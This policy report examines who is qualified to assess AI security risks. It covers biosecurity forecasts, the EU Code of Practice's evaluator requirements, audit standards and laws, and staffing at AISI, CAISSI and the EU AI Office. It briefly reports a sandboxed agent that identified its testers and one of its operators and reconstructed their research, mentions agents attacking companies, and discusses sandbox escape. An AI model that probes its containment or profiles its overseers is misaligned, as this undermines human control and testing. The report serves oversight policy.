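An earlier survey shows how hard it is to judge in advance how a new AI ability would affect risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts, most of whom had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a similar epidemic in 2028. The experts' median estimate was again 0.3% a year, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters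 gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

If people had stuck to those figures, estimates made after April 2025 should have been near 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey later that year or after, and the median was still 0.3%. They asked different people about a slightly different event, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. Some forecasters may have concluded that passing the test meant less than it had seemed to, and others may not have noticed that a model had passed it. In either case, a developer that had used the 1.5% figure to decide how much protection such a model needed would have relied on a judgment that didn't last a year.

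AI may eventually help judge how likely harm is. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is not yet known whether they do as well on conditional questions ("if this happens, how much more likely is that?"), which make up much of a risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues point out that forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Participants in their workshop had similar doubts about superforecasters.

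### Two reports on biological misuse

Specialists who agree on the facts can also give readers very different impressions of a danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports from 2025, one from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, and one from RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that users still needed substantial expertise in biology. But RAND warned that the newest language models were quickly approaching expert level and examined why misuse was becoming more plausible, while the Academies sounded much calmer.

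The main reason is that they studied different things. RAND tested general-purpose language models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) covers tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins, and excludes general chatbots. The committee had no access to classified information and said its report was "not intended to be a threat assessment". Officials from the Defense Department and the White House had told the committee they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks.

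Within that scope, the National Academies found that existing tools could design toxins, which would probably do only local harm. The tools could also model a few features related to how severe a disease is, but not reliably enough to redesign a pathogen for a pandemic. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so. The committee did not investigate how much biological risk AI poses overall or conclude that the risk is small, though readers could easily draw that conclusion from these findings.

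A shortage of computer scientists doesn't explain the difference, because the study came from the National Academies' life sciences and computing boards and their arms control committee. But even a committee this multidisciplinary can miss a risk if its instructions leave out the technology that poses it.

The Academies also recommended an "if-then" strategy that avoids some of the forecasting. Officials watch for specified developments and reassess the risk when one occurs. For example, if someone assembles good data linking the genes of viruses to how fast they spread, officials should check for new models that exploit it. Officials don't have to predict when a development will occur, which is useful because experts predicted the date for the virology test so badly. The strategy does require specialists to identify the right warning signs, and enough time to act once one appears.

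RAND's researchers also disagree. Its 2024 exercise found no significant benefit from chatbots. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They describe an extremist without formal training who succeeded in difficult chemical work, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In a June 2025 version, they warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help.

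The laboratory trial is some evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view, since the novices had newer models and still mostly failed. But the trial lasted eight weeks and tested beginners, while Brent and McKelvey also worry about determined people and those who already have some skill. A RAND report from August 2026 takes a middle position. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report treats the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable and sets out nine ways to reduce it.

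### Can only builders judge?

Since biologists can misjudge biological risk, it might seem better to rely on the people who build AI. They know what the systems can do and how they fail, which outsiders often get wrong. They also have a good claim to being better judges of the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

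People who build AI disagree about how dangerous it is. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects the arguments of people who doubt that AI is a serious threat, several of whom build or study it professionally. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, considered the distant future too uncertain to worry about usefully. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared safety research on human-level AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that people can prepare for things that are hard to predict, and that AI systems are already in use.

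(Their survey is openly on one side, since it classifies the sceptics' views by the kind of mistake they supposedly involve. Littman was also speaking in 2015, long before AI agents were breaking into real companies' systems.)

Allowing only people who build AI systems to judge their risks doesn't settle whose judgment to accept. Knowing how a system works is also different from knowing what it does. An epidemiologist can estimate how far a disease would spread without writing code, and a fraud investigator can recognise a convincing scam without knowing how a model produced it. But both need an accurate account of the system's abilities, which has to come from people who can test it.

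People who build AI also misjudge some things within their own subject. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

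Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and dismiss technical claims because they cannot check them. A report that hundreds of agents had joined an attack on another company might sound like science fiction or marketing to someone who has never watched an agent work. Doubting such claims by default is reasonable because so many predictions about technology don't come true, but it leads to serious errors when progress is fast. This habit may partly explain why superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

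An assessor who can't follow the technical argument can still ask for a demonstration, or for a prediction that can be checked within months. They can also pay another specialist who has nothing to gain from the answer to look for flaws in the argument.

### Being able to do the work and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Someone can acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with those people, and good science journalists and managers of large research projects often have it.

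Collins, a sociologist, tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were Collins's. Seven couldn't decide and two chose the physicist's. Collins, Evans and their colleagues also found that colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, were hard to catch when they pretended to see it normally. People without perfect pitch, who rarely hear anyone discuss it, were much easier to catch when they pretended to have it.

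The person who leads a security risk assessment probably needs interactional expertise in several fields and contributory expertise in at most one or two. Nobody can do the work of a virologist, a penetration tester, a machine learning researcher and an intelligence analyst, so the leader has to know what to ask each of them and notice when they use the same word to mean different things. A leader who had talked to both virologists and people who train beginners might have questioned the 30% estimate for novices with only the internet. The call from Jackson and colleagues' workshop for domain experts with "sufficient context" on AI was close to a call for interactional expertise in AI.

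A leader with interactional expertise still needs specialists on the team, because the leader can only pass on and compare what the specialists know. Interactional expertise also goes out of date, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Collins's experiments show that researchers can test whether someone has learned to discuss a field as its specialists do, at least when the field has an established community to act as judges. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test for people who assess AI risks. A written test would now be easy to cheat on, because a language model can supply fluent answers in almost any field. A live interview would be harder to cheat on. Another option that would be harder to cheat on is an exercise in which candidates receive a draft assessment containing deliberate errors, question the specialists who worked on it, and say which conclusions they no longer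 trust.

A leader who passed such a test might still be bad at estimating probabilities. Collins convinced the physicists that he understood their field, but this didn't show that he could predict its discoveries. Forecasting questions with known answers can test probability estimation separately, at little cost.

### Who gains from a high or low estimate?

Assessors can make honest mistakes about how likely harm is, but their careers, employers and budgets can also push their estimates too high or too low.

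A developer's staff have a reason to understate a risk that would delay a release. They also have reasons to overstate it, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, with an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute's expert panel gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The higher figure could be marketing or a candid estimate from someone who sees unreleased models, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. But an interest in an answer doesn't make the answer wrong. By Todd's scoring, the people with the strongest financial reason to exaggerate AI progress were the closest to the truth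 about it.

Hired evaluators depend on developers for contracts and access to models, which gives them a reason to be lenient. But they also have a reason to overstate risk, because a frightening result brings publicity and more demand for testing, and a firm that never finds a problem may look unnecessary.

People who research AI safety face a similar suspicion, that they exaggerate the danger to raise money. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all these researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but a researcher may still prefer to keep the job, so the reply doesn't answer the charge. The two writers decline to guess at the motives of individual sceptics, which is a sensible rule for both sides.

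Security agencies usually suffer more for a missed attack than for a false alarm. Suppose an official expects 50 times as much blame for failing to warn of a real attack as for warning of one that never comes. The official then minimizes expected blame by warning whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Such a warning may be reasonable, but readers would be wrong to take it to mean that an attack is likely. An agency can also have a reason to play down a risk, for example if it wants to keep using the same weakness against foreign targets.

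These are reasons to expect bias, but nobody seems to have measured how large it is among people who assess AI systems. A panel can easily guard against some of it by asking each member for a probability before anyone discusses whether to release the model, and by keeping the figures so that someone can score them later. The panel should also include people with different interests. Taking the median of many forecasts works well when some are too high and others too low, but if everyone on the panel gains from a release, their shared bias will make the median too low.

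## What qualifications do rules and standards ask of assessors?

Governments and standards bodies have begun to set conditions on who may assess an AI system. Some apply to people who test models, and others to auditors who check whether a company follows its own procedures. The most specific conditions for testers are in two appendices to the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025).

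### Testers under the EU Code

Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that run a developer's model evaluations. A team has to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. The appendix lists the kinds of evidence that can show either one:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published way of evaluating models for that risk, which must be peer-reviewed or in wide use
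- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, comparable experience from studying it or from working in one whose knowledge carries over

The list is only indicative, so a developer can accept other evidence. The condition applies to the team as a whole, so a biologist who can't program and a programmer who knows no biology can meet it together.

The evidence has to relate to the particular risk. Signatories must consider at least four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. A team drawn entirely from computing could qualify to assess cyberattacks, since cybersecurity is part of computing, but it would need a member who also knew biology to assess biological weapons. The allowance for new fields matters most for loss of control, because few people have had time to build a career in it.

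Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators and sets stricter conditions for them. They must have significant domain expertise, skill and experience in evaluating models, and procedures for keeping information secure. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they see. Summaries can easily leave out the domain expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the two appendices, describes the requirement as "relevant technical expertise (academic or professional)", which a reader could take to mean computing skills alone.

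These qualifications cover only part of an assessment. They don't apply to the lighter, often automated tests that developers run while training a model. The two appendices list no qualifications for the people who build the risk model or estimate the probability of harm, which even specialists often estimate badly.

Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in their scenarios. Even a team with doctorates would fail this condition if those attackers could get more out of the model. An outsider can check whether testers meet it, for example by having skilled red teamers attempt the same tasks and comparing the scores.

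### When nobody qualified applies

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. This means that the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and that the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Engineers can compare the scores, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether the model could cause harm in a new way.

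Another exception covers developers who look for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any. They must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators they identify. If they can't appoint anyone, they may go ahead without one, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Some exception of this kind is probably unavoidable, because a shortage of virologists could otherwise hold up a safe model. But it lets the developer decide which applicants are good enough and how much the missing evaluation matters. Appendix 3.5 gives no figure for the extra uncertainty. It also doesn't mention pay, so a developer could offer a fee that no specialist would accept and then report that nobody suitable applied. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules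 on models, receives a report on each model and could object.

Nuclear specialists are especially unlikely to answer a public call because they work under secrecy rules. If developers use the exception often, the risks with the fewest experts will get the least outside scrutiny. Developers' own teams may also be weakest on those risks, since they recruit from the same small group.

The severity of the shortage depends partly on timing. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight developers each need four outside biological evaluations a year. Each evaluation occupies one specialist for 20 business days, the minimum that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. That makes 640 days of work, or about three specialists working 220 days a year. But if half of the evaluations fall in the same 40 business days, each specialist can do only two of those 16, so the industry needs eight specialists.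 A developer may therefore fail to find a specialist in a busy month even if there are enough over the whole year.

### Three applicants for a biological evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and three people apply to join the evaluation team. The first has just finished a machine learning PhD on getting better results from AI agents. The second has worked for four years as a biosecurity analyst, studying how outbreaks and attacks could happen. The third has been a penetration tester for six years.

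The machine learning researcher can do most of the elicitation and notice when a low score comes from a software bug. The analyst knows which steps of an attack are hard and which questions would test them, and can judge how much a good answer would matter. The penetration tester can look for ways around the model's safeguards and make sure an agent running biology software can't escape its sandbox.

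Under the Code, the researcher and the analyst could form a team. The researcher's doctorate would count as technical expertise, and the analyst's four years of work exceed the three that the list suggests for domain knowledge. The researcher and the penetration tester could not form a team, because neither knows any biology. The analyst and the penetration tester might not qualify either, because they have domain knowledge and a technical skill but lack the skill that best brings out what a model can do.

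Even the researcher and the analyst might have difficulty qualifying. The PhD has to be "relevant to the systemic risk", so the developer would have to argue that research on agents is relevant to biological weapons. If the two set up a firm of outside evaluators, they would probably not qualify, since neither has experience evaluating models. They would also need procedures for keeping information secure, which the penetration tester could design. The incidents of July 2026 make a good case for hiring all three, although the qualifications listed for a biological evaluation do not include knowing how to seal a network.

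The list relies on credentials, which are an imperfect guide to performance. An analyst with four years' experience may have read many policy papers but never seen an experiment fail. Someone with two years in a virology laboratory might judge a model's answers better, but would need other evidence to qualify. The virologists who greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the 2025 laboratory trial would presumably have met the Code's conditions.

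Credentials are still useful because they are easy to check and let a regulator treat every company alike. A developer could use them to draw up a shortlist, then ask each candidate to mark a set of answers from an AI model that several specialists have already marked. This would take an afternoon and show how closely each candidate's marks match the specialists', which a CV can't show.

### The Code since August 2026

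The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers enforce the AI Act. The Code remains voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

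The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they have not committed to following the two appendices.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent developers requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose the most serious risks. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. No public decision seems to have depended yet on whether an evaluation team was qualified.

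The AI Office is still deciding how to judge whether outside evaluators are good enough. At an online workshop in July, it presented a proposal to score them on their qualifications and independence. In the European Commission's report of 21 October, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office expects evaluators to have domain expertise and evaluation skills, and to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Office warns that its views may change.

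Published scores would reduce the developer's discretion. If a developer reported that it had found nobody qualified, the AI Office could check whether any high-scoring evaluators had been available at the time.

Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop. Under the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office chose people for their experience in evaluating AI models or for influential work on how to govern such evaluations. Neither criterion requires a background in biology, weapons or power grids, though some participants may have had one. Some of the organisations probably also evaluate models for developers, and if so, they were commenting on a system that may later be used to assess them.

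### The EU's scientific panel

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may well need them, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts can come from a scientific panel that also advises the Office and alerts it to serious risks. The panel's members took up their posts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

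The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 people. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, independence from every AI provider, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Two of the areas cover cybersecurity, one for attacks that use AI and one for protecting developers' own systems. CBRN weapons share one area with manipulation, loss of control, discrimination, public health and several other subjects, so the Commission could have filled all eight areas without choosing a virologist.

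Applicants also needed a record of scientific impact in AI research or the study of AI's effects. A virologist with 30 years of laboratory experience but no work on AI would not have qualified, nor would most penetration testers. The condition makes some sense, because a domain expert who knows nothing about AI may misjudge how it changes an attack. But it restricts the panel to the few people with experience in both fields.

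The members named on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page include at least one biosecurity specialist, Jassi Pannu, who was lead author of the 2024 paper that described OpenAI's laboratory tests at Los Alamos. They also include three of the nine chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety and security chapter. These three should be good at interpreting the chapter, but they may be slow to see faults in rules they helped to write.

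The panel has sixty members, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the Commission assign a task to one lead author and two contributors, chosen partly for their expertise and availability. On a biological question, the panel's advice might rest on one or two people. A formal alert about a serious risk needs a majority of all the members, and on such a question most of them would be voting outside their own field.

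### Auditors of company procedures

The standard ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets more detailed conditions, but they apply to bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and processes for handling AI. A certificate doesn't entitle the company to label its products as certified, and an auditor could approve the processes without testing a model.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training and recent audit experience (ten days or three audits) supervised by a more experienced auditor.

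Every auditor must therefore have a background in computing or data protection, whereas a biologist on an evaluation team under the EU's Code does not need one. The biosecurity analyst in the example could not become an auditor, though a certifying body may bring in outside technical experts. Each auditor must also know the risks of the client's line of business. According to the standard, one person may not have all the other required knowledge, so the team can divide much of it among its members.

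Information security is part of this shared knowledge only "if applicable". But until about the end of 2027, the standard lets people qualify to lead an audit team by having taken part in audits of information security management instead of AI audits, presumably because few people have audited AI management yet. Security specialists may therefore lead many of the early audits.

The supervised audits give this standard an advantage over the Code, because an experienced person watches the candidate work and evaluates the result. But the audits test skill at auditing, and a good auditor might still be unable to find a vulnerability in a sandbox.

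### Audits under US state law

Illinois passed the first US law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

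Auditors must also be free of financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Their reports cover whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and how sound its internal controls are. When Illinois enacted the law, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

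Expertise in frontier-model safety mostly means expertise in machine learning. This is reasonable for a compliance audit, since an auditor doesn't need to know virology to check whether a developer carried out a promised biological assessment. Judging the quality of that assessment does require knowing virology, so a company could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak procedure.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects AI auditors to work much as accounting firms do (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). But accountants have long had professional exams and detailed rules on what an audit must cover, while AI auditors are only starting to develop these.

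California has since taken a step towards such a profession. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The governor's office describes them as the first US standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A registry makes auditors easier to find, but how much a listing shows about their ability depends on what the state checks before adding them. Accreditation, perhaps through a federal clearinghouse, could be a stronger test.

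### Who tests security knowledge?

The US NICE framework lists the knowledge and skills needed for cybersecurity jobs. It has an entry on AI security, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines as the ability to protect AI from cyberattacks, contain it where it is in use, and reduce the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent. This definition roughly matches the three kinds of risk that a security risk assessment covers.

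NIST (2024), the US standards agency, describes entries like this one as clusters of knowledge and skill statements that apply across many jobs. An employer might use the entry to write a job advertisement, or a college to plan a course, but it doesn't license anyone to do anything. Its sources include NIST's guide to AI risk, a Defense Department framework for cyber staff, and programmes that train students in AI and cybersecurity. These are mostly about computing, so the entry is unlikely to help an employer find someone who can recognise when a user has a dangerous plan for a biological virus.

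Training companies offer courses and certificates that match the framework. SANS's *SEC536*, for example, is a course on penetration testing of AI systems. A certificate that depends on a practical exam measures performance more directly than a doctorate does, but a company that sells both the course and the certificate has a reason not to fail too many people. None of the rules described above requires such a certificate.

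The table compares what each set of conditions requires.

| Conditions for | Security knowledge | Knowledge of other fields of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' teams under the EU Code | Needed if the risk is cyberattacks | Needed for the risk in question |
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | Same, plus secure procedures of their own | Significant expertise in the risk in question |
| EU scientific panel | Two of eight areas, and a member needs only one | CBRN weapons are part of one area |
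| ISO/IEC 42006 auditors | The team needs it "if applicable" | The client's line of business |
| Illinois auditors | Expertise in frontier-model safety | None mentioned in the law firms' summaries |
| NICE entry on AI security (not a requirement) | The whole subject | Little or none |

None of these conditions includes a security exam. The hypothetical penetration tester would be a strong candidate for an evaluation of cyberattacks, but would get no credit on the biological weapons team and would struggle to join the scientific panel. With a year of AI work, some training and a few supervised audits, the same person could certify companies' AI procedures. Tests for harms unrelated to hacking are the most likely to lack a penetration tester, although their sandboxes can fail too.

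## Do today's evaluation bodies have the people they need?

Government institutes and independent evaluators recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the developers whose models they test. Their staff pages and job advertisements give a rough idea of who they have hired and who they are still looking for.

### Staff and vacancies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the largest of these bodies. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community, so it should have people who know how governments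 judge whether an attack is likely.

AISI also recruits people from outside computing. In May 2026 it advertised a post on its Chem Bio team, which assesses whether AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology (AI Security Institute, 2026). Other advertisements from that summer, such as its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, were for computing specialists.

Job advertisements show which skills a body wants, but not whether anyone suitable applied, accepted or stayed. A post may be vacant because the body's only specialist has just left. Staff pages are incomplete too. AISI's figure of 100 has no breakdown by profession, so it could include two biologists or 20.

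Having the right people doesn't guarantee that they look at every test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the agent's human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI therefore had engineers who knew how resourceful a sandboxed agent could be, but it was still slow to reconsider the open internet connection in the test that went wrong three months later.

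The US body, CAISSI (called CAISI until recently), is part of NIST, the standards agency, and publishes less about its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it tiny and gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In December 2025 it had 17 assignments under the government's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Spread evenly, the budget comes to about $590,000 per assignment, compared with the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that METR used on a single investigation, of the Hugging Face attack.

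A job advertisement for NIST's Frontier Assessment team shows how a small body stretches its staff. The position combined six tasks, and few people do all six well. The person hired would invent ways to evaluate AI, follow threats to national security, assess economically important abilities, write briefings, build technical infrastructure and track how AI spreads.

The advertisement for the Agent Security team is more realistic. NIST asked for expertise in at least one of three areas: building software that trains, runs or evaluates AI; research in adversarial machine learning or deep learning; and cybersecurity. Requiring all three would have ruled out most applicants, since specialists in machine learning and in security often know little of each other's work. But the team could still hire five people who all have expertise in the same area and none in the other two.

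### A biology job for computer people

In another advertisement, NIST sought someone to evaluate biological AI models, such as tools for designing molecules. The post was classed as a federal information technology job, and applicants' basic experience "must be IT related". They also needed at least a year of specialised experience, including research on biological AI models and an understanding of their security implications. Applicants couldn't qualify through education, so a virologist who had never worked on AI would have been ineligible, as they would be for the EU's scientific panel.

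The requirement makes sense for this post. Most of the listed duties are computing, such as adapting models, writing test software and calculating the uncertainty of the results. The new employee would also work with biology experts, who could supply the laboratory experience. Without those experts there would be a problem, because one of the duties is to analyse what a model's abilities mean for biosecurity, and a good programmer could write a convincing analysis based on a mistaken idea of what happens in a laboratory.

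According to NIST's December 2025 page, the center was looking for cyber experts, biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists, as well as engineers and measurement specialists. The page doesn't mention chemists, although it lists chemistry as one of three subjects in which the center evaluates models. The center may have already had chemists or expected to find them elsewhere in government.

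### The EU office and METR

The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. A year earlier, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety and security chapter had backed a call from a group of AI experts for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the AI Act. If the evaluation unit and the AI safety unit are the same, it had just over a third of the staff the experts called for.

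The chairs praised the Office's staff but said urgent deadlines took up their time. As a result, nobody had the job of following the newest AI research and working out what it meant for the Office, and the chairs wanted a separate unit to do this. Their statement is mostly about technical talent. The Office could meet the target by hiring 100 excellent machine learning researchers and no virologists, although it can consult its 60-member scientific panel on some other subjects.

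Independent evaluators work on a smaller scale. METR's team for the Hugging Face investigation had three people, one on loan from Redwood Research, and didn't need a biologist. A small evaluator can reasonably specialise, as long as readers don't assume its approval covers risks it didn't examine.

### How to borrow an expert

A body that can't hire a specialist may be able to borrow one through a secondment, in which the specialist keeps a post at a university or laboratory and works at the evaluator for a fixed period. NIST has a similar arrangement for guest researchers. Its news page also mentions a research agreement between the center and OpenMined, a non-profit, and joint work with AISI.

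Evaluation bodies also draw expertise from other agencies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations and develops and carries out tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department matters most for weapons, because its national laboratories employ nuclear scientists whom a small civilian office could never recruit. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its review of 2025 describes exercises with national security partners to prepare for new AI abilities. AISI also funds outside researchers through programmes that drew thousands of proposals.

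According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the President chose Clayton in October 2026 to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. These groups could help decide how much risk the public should accept, but only the AI companies and infrastructure operators are likely to be much help in testing a model.

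An organization that relies on borrowed expertise can lose it if the lender withdraws it. Anthropic faced this risk in 2026, when a dispute over military contracts threatened its nuclear testing. A university may recall a seconded researcher at the start of term, just as a developer finishes a new model.

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, shows how the work can be divided. The government chose the subject, specialists prepared and reviewed the questions, and Scale ran the test on the models. This leaves the government to analyse the results.

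That last step still needs a chemist to judge whether a model's correct answers include the ones an attacker would need, or mostly cover procedures found in every textbook. CAISSI can ask the intelligence agencies how many people might try to use such answers. Paying a company to build and run a test saves CAISSI a great deal of work, but CAISSI still needs its own specialists, or at least a reliable way to reach some.

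### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The main instructions for federal testing come from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The table summarises the parts that affect assessors, based on the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Task | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Build a classified test of how well AI models can hack | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA |
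| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Design a voluntary scheme for testing those models before release | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Recruit more cybersecurity specialists | The Office of Personnel Management |

The order names NIST only as one of several bodies to consult, and it doesn't mention CAISSI. But Reuters reported in October that CAISSI has a role in the administration's testing framework.

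The classified test covers only hacking. The NSA and CISA are suitable choices for it because they employ many people who know how attacks on computers work. The order does not require anyone to test whether a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon. CAISI tests for those risks under separate voluntary agreements with developers. Those developers now include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

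Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, before other trusted partners receive it. The EU's Code gives 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations, so US testers who lose a week looking for the right specialist will fall short of it.

The arrangement is only partly voluntary. The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of having the NSA assess their models' hacking abilities, and that the agency need not tell them the result. The NSA would still need a developer's help to test a model that nobody outside the company can use. The government also has stronger tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access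 to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

According to the same analysis, from the body that advises Congress, the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the test, and what resources they will have. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the test and the scheme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not check who was doing the testing or how.

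### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious cause. The chairs of the EU Code attribute AISI's success in hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to much higher pay than is usual in government, a team of headhunters who travelled as far as California, and a faster hiring process. They warn that if the EU recruits in its usual way, many good candidates will go to bodies like AISI. AISI made all three changes, so its example doesn't show which mattered most. A government that raised salaries but took nine months to make an offer might still lose its best applicants.

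Some British public bodies pay less than AISI. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute offered between £45,505 and £51,465 for a post in its Offensive Security Unit, which is part of a government programme on AI security. Experienced penetration testers can often earn considerably more at private firms.

In the US, hiring rules may be less of an obstacle than they look. NIST advertised its posts under "direct-hire authority", which lets agencies with a severe shortage of candidates appoint a qualified applicant without rating and ranking everyone who applied. However, both the biology and the agent security posts can come with a one-year trial period. Employment then ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the person is in the public interest. People with a secure job elsewhere might hesitate to accept that.

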